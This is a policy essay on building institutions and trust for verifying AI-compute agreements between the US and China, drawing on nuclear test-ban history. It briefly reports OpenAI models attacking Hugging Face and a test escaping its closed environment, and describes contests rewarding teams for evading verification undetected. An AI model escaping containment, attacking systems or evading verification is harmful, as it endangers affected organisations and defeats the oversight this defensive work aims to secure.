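The working group needs members who already have laboratories and funding. The seismologists' meetings in Geneva were cheap because national institutes did most of the work between sessions, at their own governments' expense. NORSAR existed because the United States had paid for a huge array of seismometers in Norway under a 1968 agreement. A committee of AI experts without laboratories to support it would produce little more than reports about verification.

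NORSAR kept its expertise through cutbacks by two funders, but only narrowly. In April 1976 its American funder decided to shrink the array in favour of single stations elsewhere. The staff responded by designing a much smaller kind of array, and the first one, which opened in 1985, became a model for other countries. NORSAR also earned money by assessing earthquake risks and modelling rock for oil exploration. Norway's foreign ministry later cut its funding for many years. According to Ringdal and colleagues, funding did not return to its 1999 level in real terms until about 2021, and only then could NORSAR recruit a new generation of specialists.

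AI skills will become outdated faster than skills in seismology. An expert who spent 2026 learning to tap one generation of data-centre cables will know much less about the cables used in 2029. A laboratory should therefore budget for new equipment every two or three years, and a reserve secretariat should hold an exercise at least once a year.

An independent research group could run a useful public database of reports about AI without a laboratory or any government's permission. Krawec (2026) proposes this in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, based on a database at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's database gathers news reports, scientific papers, social media posts and commercial announcements about nuclear programmes twice a day, and analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they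 follow. Krawec thinks full inventories of data-centre hardware are much less feasible for now, because they need a central body that can compel companies to report. The public database would miss whatever companies keep secret, but it would give a few analysts daily practice at the work inspectors do before a visit.

### The proposed AI Verification Consortium

The most complete proposal for a new body is the AI Verification Consortium, which IFP put forward in August 2026. CAISI and the AI industry would lead it together, and philanthropists would provide some of the funding. It would determine what governments and companies want to verify about AI computing and by when, track which technologies are on course, and make grants to the teams building them.

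It would also arrange shared hardware for testing, run the prize competitions and coordinate the pilot data centre. In the contest over mock agreements, judges would first check each team's written design for weaknesses. Each team that passed would get a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, and run real AI work on it. Teams could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

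This design avoids the Trilateral Initiative's main weakness, because the consortium would always have something to test. Its mandate also wouldn't limit it to one device, so it could move its grants to power sensors if network taps failed.

The consortium's other difficulty is trust. IFP thinks philanthropists could set it up without the government, but argues for involving Washington from the start because companies may not cooperate closely otherwise, the government knows what an international agreement would have to verify, and its involvement would build confidence in the technology. Chinese officials, however, might have less confidence in a device that an American agency and American companies had developed together. IFP suggests that national AI institutes could enter teams in the competition. Inviting a Chinese team would help, especially if that team could attack everyone else's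 devices and publish what it found.

### The bodies that already exist

CAISI is the nearest thing the United States has to a test laboratory for AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. IFP proposes at least $84 million a year, more than eight times as much. A larger budget also has support on the political right, where the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, recommended $50 million to $100 million.

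IFP thinks independence matters more than size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official, to post staff inside AI companies, and to pay the companies for security and verification work. Those staff would learn things that no outside inspector could, but they would be poor candidates for a neutral inspectorate. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that criticised the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is reasonable work for an American agency, but it would not help persuade China to accept CAISI as a neutral inspector.

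The international network of AI institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission. It has no central laboratory, and its members pay for their own work. They have tested AI models together, which gives them practice in agreeing on methods. IFP recommends that they also develop verification technology together. China isn't a member, so for an agreement between the United States and China, the network is like the seismologists' group without the Soviet Union. The network could still prepare a working method and invite China later. Soviet experts joined the seismologists late, in 1976–77, which suggests that a country's absence at the beginning need not make the effort fail.

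The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes Chinese and American experts. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and their job is to summarise existing research on non-military AI in a yearly report. The panel could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is. It has no equipment to test and no mandate to design inspections, so advocates shouldn't count on it to become an inspectorate.

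None of these bodies brings working experts from the main rivals together to run shared tests, as the seismologists did. IFP recommends using the new American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A small technical group attached to that dialogue would be the closest equivalent. It would need a harmless way to practise the skills used in verification, as earthquakes provided for the seismologists. Training a small open-weight model would do. Each side could record the power use and network traffic of an identical run on ordinary chips, then see whether the other side could work out from the recordings what the chips had done. Neither would have to reveal a secret, and a group of 20 people could begin within months of getting permission.

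### Signs that a body is failing

A body in trouble usually keeps holding meetings, so its funders need something better to look at than its calendar.

The staff of a standing body lose their skills if they have nothing to test for a year. Funders should ask what the body tried to verify in the past 12 months, who tried to defeat its method, and what went wrong. If nothing went wrong, the tests were probably too easy.

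A mandate that names one device is also dangerous, because the staff will defend the device after better ones appear. The seismologists' mandate covered measures "to detect and to identify seismic events", and they could switch from telex to satellite links without asking anyone. The mandate was still a little narrow, because a test ban also needs sensors for sound waves and radioactive particles. The Arlington centre later added data from those sensors. An AI body's mandate should be to find out what chips are doing, by any method that works.

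Members who lose interest rarely resign. Instead, they send delegates who can contribute less, such as a diplomat rather than an engineer, or an engineer with no time to work between meetings. A company might send its lobbyist. A standing body should count how many delegates have contributed data, code or equipment since the last session, and treat a one-third drop as seriously as a one-third budget cut. Late payment is another early sign of lost interest, as the test-ban Commission is finding.

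### Present work or pure reserve

A body held in reserve can spend all its time preparing for the agreement, but it will have to justify its existence every year. Giving it work to do now, such as testing AI models for a government, makes it easier to defend but leaves it less time to prepare.

Suppose a reserve body has a 20% chance of losing its funding each year, and a working body only 5%. If both survive until an agreement arrives, the working body is 60% as useful, because other duties took up much of its time. Multiplying the chance of survival by usefulness gives the following values. (The numbers are invented.)

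| Agreement arrives after | Reserve body | Working body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 years | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 years | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 8 years | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The reserve body is better if the wait is under three years, and the working body is better if it is longer. Forecasts for network taps put a complete tool at least several years away, so most AI bodies should have work to do now. The comparison leaves out the value of that work, and including it would favour the working body further. But the result depends on the 60% figure. If present tasks are so unlike the future job that the working body is only 30% as useful, it doesn't become the better choice until the seventh year.

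The work these bodies do now should therefore build the skills the agreement will need. IFP suggests that companies could use verification tools to show one another that they had kept certain dangerous data, such as research on making viruses more infectious, out of their models' training. Checking such promises would give a laboratory practice for a treaty, which writing general guidance on AI risk would not.

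Some skills, such as entering a rival's data centre, sealing equipment and dealing with a host who is trying to hide something, have no everyday use. A body that works for one government is also poorly placed to employ inspectors who must seem neutral to another. A small reserve of inspectors is therefore worth paying for even if it waits a long time to be needed. It could be perhaps 15 people attached to a working laboratory in a country both rivals can tolerate. They should hold a mock inspection every year in a real data centre, with rewards for the host's staff if they fool the inspectors.

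## Building working trust between rival governments and companies

Inspectors who rehearse only with their own colleagues won't know the inspectors they have to work with on the other side. Suppose an agreement is in force in 2031, and a network tap in a Chinese data centre stops sending hashes for six hours. An American analyst who has never met her Chinese counterpart can only report a possible violation or ignore it. If they had tested the taps together, she would know that this model of tap sometimes overheats and would have his phone number. They would also have agreed how long a gap can last before they treat it as more than a fault.

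Working trust here means that each side knows whom to call, has tested equipment with the other, and accepts the same measurements. Neither side has to believe that the other wants to keep the agreement, because verification is supposed to make that belief unnecessary. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one controlled by someone who is trying to convince you that it complies. In the second case, the checker has to learn how to interpret the other side's signals, which two governments can do even while spying on each other.

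### Two nuclear tests in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. A companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions followed in 1976. Neither country ratified either treaty until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion on the other's territory. The Soviet Union preferred distant seismometers. The Reagan administration considered those too inaccurate, and from 1983 it pressed for measurements at the test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, works like this:

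1. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb.
2. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, making it shorter and shorter.
3. Instruments send rapid pulses down the cable and time the echoes, which shows how much of it is left.
4. Analysts work out the speed of the shock wave, and from that the size of the explosion.

In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two sides decided to settle the argument with a Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode one device at its own test site, and both teams would measure both explosions on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The governments agreed in December 1987 to design the experiment, and the first test took place in Nevada eight months later, on 17 August 1988. A White House statement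 in the Reagan Library (1988) gave the test's purpose as making it easier to agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty. The second test followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan.

Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, put the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone. The on-site measurements reportedly came to about 115 kilotons for the American team and 122 for the Soviet one. If so, the highest of the three figures was only 8% above the lowest, and all were well under the limit. The match suggests that the seismologists who thought distant measurements were good enough may have been right, and that the dispute was partly about whose method to accept, though one explosion can't show how accurate a method usually is. The White House, however, said in a statement on the day of the Soviet test, also in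 the Reagan Library (1988), that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

The verification rules that the two governments signed in June 1990 allowed both on-site and seismic measurements, and the two treaties took effect that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the treaty they had argued about for so long.

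Some of the credit belongs to the political thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev. Before he came to power, American drilling crews would never have been allowed into Semipalatinsk. But political thaws don't last, and the experiment helped the two sides settle a dispute more than ten years old before this one ended.

The personal ties proved more useful than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". He became Russia's minister for atomic energy in 1992. In the following years, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material left vulnerable by the Soviet collapse. Scientists on both sides trace this cooperation to the joint work in 1988, though participants tend to remember such projects fondly.

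### Rehearsals between friends

Britain and Norway, which were not rivals, began a similar project in 2007. In a reversal of their real positions, Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Britain played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors visited a mock-up of a dismantling plant in 2008 and returned in June 2009 to watch the hosts take apart a pretend warhead. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the second visit included the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers. The countries swapped roles in 2010.

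Swapping roles taught each side what the other worries about. Someone who has been both host and inspector knows why a locked door looks suspicious and why it may have to stay locked. The exercises were also easy to repeat. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015), students from universities in six countries, including Russia and Egypt, had taken part in six smaller versions designed to find out what gives people confidence in an inspection.

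That confidence is fragile even between close allies. The United States and Britain had worked together on warhead verification since 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). Yet FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes how their mock dismantlement in 2010–11 showed that confidence in the process could be easily disrupted. American and Chinese inspectors should expect their confidence to be even more fragile, and should rehearse investigating false alarms before one occurs.

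Friendly governments could run the same kind of exercise for AI now. A British team might hide a training run in its own cluster while a Japanese team looked for it, and then they would swap roles. The teams would learn which procedures confuse people and which devices break, but not whether China would accept any of it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He kept export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first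 AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and never held a second round. The same day, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that Trump's public position didn't match his government's private diplomacy.

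The summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement, but each government published a list of outcomes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both lists include a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the American text, the dialogue is already established and the next exchange will happen "by" November, while in the Chinese text the two sides "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue and will talk "in" November. Neither passage defines an incident, which is a larger problem than these small differences in wording. The Chinese list, reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they still didn't have one in September.

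Bessent later said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

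Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one side's spoken account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. In November 2024, both governments put in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is broader, but a remark in an interview is easier to deny than a written statement.

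This is still more contact than the two countries had a year earlier. Wang Zichen, an analyst in Beijing quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw the September emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make relations more durable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An advocate with access to either delegation should ask for a named duty office on each side and a monthly test call.

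### Scientists and companies

Scientists can often start cooperating before their governments do. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near each country's nuclear test site. American instruments were running in Soviet Kazakhstan two years before the governments' official experiment. The Black Rock Desert wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* describes how the scientists set off 10 tons of TNT under a Nevada desert in April 1988. Seismologists use blasts of known size to calibrate their instruments.

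The private project showed that the Soviet government would allow American instruments into one of its most secret regions, which must have made the official experiment easier to propose. This is fairly good evidence that the project influenced policy, although Gorbachev's willingness to open up partly explains both the project and the experiment.

There is less evidence from AI. Western and Chinese scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and published joint lists of things AI systems should never do. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on military AI since 2019, five years before the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with the meetings having influenced the leaders, but officials had plenty of other reasons to make that statement. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that AI must stay "under human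 control", a day after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had used similar words at the UN Security Council, but repeating a phrase doesn't commit anyone to anything. Western and Chinese scientists would test the relationship better by measuring the same training run and comparing results.

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already done something like that. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. *Wired* reported that Anthropic would still allow access for safety testing, so cooperation on safety survived a commercial dispute. There is no public sign that the tests affected either company's release dates. They also covered only released models,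 while a pacing agreement would have to cover models that companies are still hiding from each other.

### Building tools alone or together

A government that develops a verification tool alone can move faster, but its rival may refuse to install it. IFP thinks the work is so urgent that setting it up quickly probably matters more than international support. It concedes that American involvement could reduce foreign governments' confidence in the technology, and that ideally several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to observe it.

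Suppose an American team working alone would finish in two years, with a 30% chance that China accepts the tool, while a joint team would need four years but have a 70% chance. A third team works alone but publishes its designs and agrees on a test plan with Chinese engineers, which takes two and a half years and gives a 55% chance. The table multiplies the chance of acceptance by the years of use left before the tool stops being needed. (All the inputs are invented.)

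| The tool is needed until | Alone | Alone, with open designs and a shared test plan | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.9 | **1.4** | 0.7 |
| Year 8 | 1.8 | **3.0** | 2.8 |
| Year 12 | 3.0 | 5.2 | **5.6** |

IFP's preference for working alone is right if the need for the tool ends within five and a half years, because working alone is then worth more than full joint development. If China refuses the tool, the team can also start again with Chinese partners. If that takes four more years and has the usual 70% chance of success, starting alone is worth 2.8 by year 8, the same as working together from the start. China's opinion doesn't matter for a tool that only American companies will use.

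The CORRTEX case suggests that developing a method quickly isn't enough to get a rival to accept it. The American method was ready by 1983, but five years of pressure didn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept it. The Soviets agreed only after both sides had used their own methods on the same explosions. The history is also a reason to favour the middle column, because the Americans needed Soviet help only to test CORRTEX, not to invent it.

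Several cheaper steps stop short of joint development:

- **A shared list of claims.** Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* notes that some tools can check only one kind of claim, such as that a cluster is serving customers and not training a model, and asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Two governments could compare lists in an afternoon. IFP adds that they could discuss whether they would inspect each other or use a third party.
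- **A shared test plan.** Each side builds its own device, both agree in advance what it must withstand, and each attacks the other's.
- **Open designs.** Each side makes its own copies from the same published drawings, so it doesn't have to trust the other's factory.

Openness doesn't have to slow the work much. IFP cites the ZPrize contests, which paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs and made every entry open-source. Average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. People will also use a rival country's tool if they can run it themselves. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff turned to closed American models, but the safeguards blocked them. They fought the attack with an open Chinese model instead, Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council.

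Keeping the device's design secret would mostly keep out independent researchers who might find a flaw before a cheating state does. Publishing the design also helps states that intend to cheat, but they would take their own copies apart anyway.

For most verification tools in 2026, advocates should fund teams that work independently and publish their results, and focus diplomacy on the test plan. Full joint development makes more sense for the few parts that neither side could accept if the other built them, such as a sealed facility that processes both sides' secrets.

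### How contact fails

Joint work can leak secrets through equipment or people. A CORRTEX cable raised fears that it would pick up clues to a bomb's design because it sat so close to the bomb. IFP warns that some AI verification mechanisms give attackers and disloyal insiders more ways into a data centre. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and research leads, some of whom China would naturally send to a joint test. China presumably wants similar information about Americans. Each delegation should assume that the other includes spies, and bring only models, chips and data that it could accept being made public. American delegates will also need lawyers, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export.

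Governments also cut off contact to show anger. China cancelled three sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of US weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI channel could easily be cut off too. One of Xi's main requests in September was looser chip controls, but the Commerce Department tightened the controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

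Washington and Moscow have managed better with their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have exchanged routine notices day and night since 1988, including more than 25,000 messages under the New START treaty alone. When Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, it stopped most of the treaty's notices but said it would keep announcing missile launches. Russia had its own reasons to continue, since an unannounced launch might look like an attack. This is a good reason to give a channel routine work that both sides need. The AI channel could, for example, carry advance notice of large cybersecurity tests, because a test that escapes its closed environment, as OpenAI's did in July, can look like an attack by a government.

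A channel may also depend on one or two people. Bessent has been the public face of the American side, and a new Treasury secretary might have no interest in AI. Mikhailov's promotion was lucky for the Americans who knew him, but an advocate can't plan on a contact being promoted. At least two people on each side should know their counterparts, and a successor should attend several meetings before the person they are replacing leaves.

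Joint tests need little money. If twenty experts each spend eight weeks a year on them, that adds up to about three years of work, which might cost $1 million including travel. But if all twenty came from the 50 or so people now working on AI verification, the field would lose about 6% of its labour. Some of the experts should therefore come from nuclear laboratories and chip companies.

### Telling a working channel from a ceremonial one

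Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 exchanged test messages every hour, and the Americans sometimes sent passages of Shakespeare. A funder or legislator can judge a channel for AI by whether its operators also test it regularly.

| Question | Working channel | Ceremonial channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | A duty officer, at any hour, who can wake someone with authority | A minister's office, during working hours |
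| When was the last test call? | Last month, unannounced, answered in minutes | At the opening ceremony |
| What have both sides measured? | The same training run, with the differences explained | Nothing, though they have exchanged presentations |
| What bad news has it carried? | A minor incident that embarrassed the sender | Complaints about the other side |
| What happened after the last quarrel? | The next scheduled call took place | One side stopped answering |

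If a duty officer answers 20 out of 20 unannounced test calls, the caller can be 95% confident that the officer answers more than 86% of such calls, at least in quiet times. Callers should also confirm each other's identity with codes exchanged in person, because AI systems can now imitate a person's voice.

A harder test is a drill based on a real event. American and Chinese officials could work through the July attack on Hugging Face hour by hour, establishing when the company knew, when its government knew, and when Washington would have called Beijing. If the two delegations can't agree on whether the attack deserved a call, they should settle that first, because the September texts left the question open.

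## Ordering the investments and deciding when to stop

A working group, a test laboratory and a reserve secretariat for AI verification would together cost perhaps $15 million to $45 million a year, not including the cost of drafting laws or keeping records. Grants for the best-known family of verification devices came to only $4.1 million in 2024. Advocates will therefore have to postpone many good ideas, and four rules give a rough order for the rest.

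1. Start with anything that nobody can recover later, such as training logs.
2. Then start whatever has the longest lead time.
3. Then build what other items depend on. Inspectors need records to inspect, and a trigger needs somebody who can measure it.
4. Among the remaining items, prefer those that would suit several different tools.

Suiting several tools comes last because it makes an investment safer, not more urgent.

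To compare lead times, an advocate has to count back from the date each item will be needed. The table does this for a verification tool that matures in January 2030, using the longer end of each lead-time guess.

| Item | Lead time | Latest start | What a later start loses for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard for records | 5 years | January 2025 | Little, if companies keep the raw facts |
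| Legal hook | 3 years | January 2027 | Possibly the political window |
| Test laboratory | 2 years | January 2028 | Little |
| Reserve secretariat | 1 year | January 2029 | Little |
| Sealed commitments to training logs | A few weeks | December 2029 | Proof of every earlier log |

Log commitments should come first. Their lead time is short enough that companies could leave them until the last month of 2029, but they would then have no trustworthy records to show for 2027 and 2028.

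The international standard is already about two years late, which is a reason to start now. But experts who set a format five years ahead will probably leave out something the tool needs.

A law with a trigger should come after the work on measuring the trigger, but Congress may be willing to pass the law only before that work is done.

When the rules disagree, it helps to estimate how much value would be lost by delaying each item a year, and divide that by the item's cost. Suppose a record format costs 3 units and each year without it loses 4 units of its value. The loss is then about 1.3 per unit of cost. A secretariat costing 6 units may be worth far more in total, but if work on it could start a year later and it would still open on time, waiting that year loses nothing.

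### Which tool to try first

The option worth most is not always the one to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a company that wants a cheaper way to make something. It can develop either of two processes, or both in turn, but will use only one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, with equal odds | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |

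At 10% interest per period, the company should develop omega before alpha, though most people would guess the opposite order. Developing only alpha is worth 55.5, while developing only omega is worth 19.7, and alpha is also cheaper, quicker and safer. But if omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, and it can still turn to alpha if omega fails. Starting with omega is therefore worth slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 against 55.9).

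Weitzman proved a general rule for such searches. Each option has a reservation price, which is the payoff in hand at which the searcher would be indifferent between stopping and trying that option. The rule is to try the option with the highest reservation price first, and to stop when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every untried option. If an option costs *c* and pays *R* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is *R* − *c*/*p*, ignoring interest. An option with a small chance of a large payoff therefore ranks higher than its average payoff suggests.

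A funder choosing between network taps and power sensors has a similar problem, since an agreement may need only one of them. She should look early at any tool that would end the search if it worked, even if it will probably fail. One example is a cheap sensor that could check a whole data centre.

The rule is less useful for choosing institutions, because an agreement needs records, a law and inspectors at once. The rule also fails when the searcher can afford only some of the options. For example, a company that could develop only one process should choose alpha.

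Two of Weitzman's other remarks do apply to institutions. He thought it plausible that a searcher should favour an option whose result also provides information about the others, which is a good argument for joint experiments. He also noted that a cheap, low-risk project can be worth doing first if it brings some benefit while the search continues. Incident reports are a good example because they are useful whichever tool arrives.

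### How early is too early

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But work that corrects a movement's direction or helps it grow benefits from an early start, and he thought it could plausibly be worth ten times as much now as later. He also favoured building up money and political influence early, because people can decide later how to use them.

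By this reasoning, training hardware-security specialists should come before writing an inspection manual for one model of tap. But Ord wrote when surveyed experts expected human-level AI in about 25 to 35 years. If the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are right that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, there is little time to grow a movement first.

Ord also considered serial depth, the number of stages that must happen in sequence, as when builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least certain about this factor, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Diplomacy is much slower. The seismologists in Geneva took about 18 years to get from their mandate to a full-scale test system, so lead time should count for more in treaties than it did in Ord's essay.

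In March 2026 Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. An advocate can make the same calculation for an institution, but the answer depends heavily on the forecast. Ord cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who estimates a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. If an institution is useless once transformative AI arrives, one that opens in January 2029 keeps 72% of its value, and one that opens in January 2033 keeps only 37%.

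Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, according to Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, though Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that by some estimates AI could be training its own more powerful successors by the summer of 2027, but they think it is too early to give up on policy.

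A portfolio should therefore contain something that would help by mid-2027 and something that would still help in 2035. By 2035 the leading companies, the chips and the political leaders may all have changed, so the slowest projects should depend least on conditions specific to 2026.

### A portfolio with a budget of 10

Suppose an advocate has a budget of 10 and five candidates. She puts the chance that verification and mediation tools both mature at 20%, verification tools alone at 30%, mediation tools alone at 20%, and neither at 30%. (All the figures are invented.)

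| Item | Cost | Both mature | Verification only | Mediation only | Neither | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record format | 3 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Reserve secretariat | 6 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Joint experiment | 2 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| AI-arbitration rules | 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Trigger law | 4 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 8.6 |

She gets the last column by multiplying each payoff by its probability, adding the results and subtracting the cost. For the record format, that is 4 + 6 + 1 + 1.5 − 3, or 9.5.

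The secretariat has the highest net value but takes 6 of the 10. The best use of the remaining 4 is the experiment and the arbitration rules, which brings the total to 24.8. If she leaves the secretariat out, she can choose the format, the experiment and the law, which together take 9 and total 26.1. No other set that fits within the 10 has a higher total.

The two sets also differ in what they risk. The next table shows what each would bring, after costs.

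| Set | Both mature | Verification only | Mediation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, experiment and law | 51 | 46 | 6 | 3 |
| Secretariat, experiment and arbitration rules | 57 | 45 | 7 | −5 |

The set without the secretariat makes a small gain even if no tool ever matures.

Its lead depends on the forecast. If the advocate becomes more hopeful about verification and changes the probabilities to 30%, 40%, 10% and 20%, the totals are 34.9 without the secretariat and 34.8 with it. With totals this close, a better forecast isn't worth paying for, and she could reasonably pick the set that can't lose money.

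A slightly larger budget would make much more difference. With 11 instead of 10, she could buy the format, the experiment and the secretariat, worth 31.5 under the original probabilities. Before giving up on the secretariat, she should ask whether a smaller one would be enough. If it cost 5 and its payoffs fell from 40 to 35, the three items would cost 10 and be worth 30.

### What the sum leaves out

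The calculation treats the items as independent, but a secretariat with no records to inspect would be worth much less. If its payoffs halve whenever the format is missing, the set with the secretariat, the experiment and the arbitration rules falls from 24.8 to 14.8. The best affordable set that includes the secretariat then pairs it with only the format, at 23.5.

Items can also overlap. The trigger law might require some of the same records as the voluntary format, and adding their payoffs would then count those records twice. In the original example, an overlap worth more than 1.3 would put the secretariat's set ahead.

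The advocate can also invest in stages. Suppose she invests in the format and the experiment now, and the experiment shows for certain whether verification tools will mature. She then invests in the law if they will and in the arbitration rules if they won't. This plan is worth 27.9, 1.8 more than investing in the law immediately. No real experiment would be that informative, so the true gain from waiting is smaller.

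Congress might also lose interest while she waits. Even if waiting would let her run a perfect experiment, she should invest in the law now if the chance that it will become impossible to pass in the meantime is above about 24%.

### Spending goodwill

A senator who regrets helping an advocate once may not agree to another meeting. Weitzman's paper covers a problem with the same structure, in which a gold-mining machine may break down permanently after each mine. The owner should dig first where the gold divided by the chance of a breakdown is largest.

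Suppose a reporting duty is worth 10, and asking for it has a 5% chance of ending the relationship with the senator. An inspection law is worth 40, and asking for it has a 40% chance of ending the relationship. The ratio of value to risk is 200 for the reporting duty and 100 for the inspection law, so the advocate should ask for the reporting duty first. If every request succeeds, she can expect 10 + 0.95 × 40 = 48 by starting with the reporting duty, and 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 by starting with the inspection law.

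The items also draw on the goodwill of different people. Companies would have to accept the record format, Congress would have to pass the law, and the White House and Beijing would have to permit the joint experiment. Asking each of them for one thing is easier than asking one committee for three, which is another advantage of the set without the secretariat.

### Congress in January 2027

Political opportunities can appear and disappear within weeks. On 16 September 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of passing an AI law before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Seven weeks later, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next morning, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicted that a strong AI law would pass in the first few months of 2027.

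President Trump would still have to sign it. Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the defeat could turn him against the advisers who led him to it, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

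The majority may also divide over AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect this in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, because very different kinds of Democrats won. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) had already described, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, many competing proposals whose sponsors wanted to be ready for a victory.

An advocate who arrives in January with a new bill would have to compete with all of these. It would be easier to ask every sponsor to add the same short clause, so that it matters less which bill wins. The clause could, for example, let an agency accept any verification method that passes its tests.

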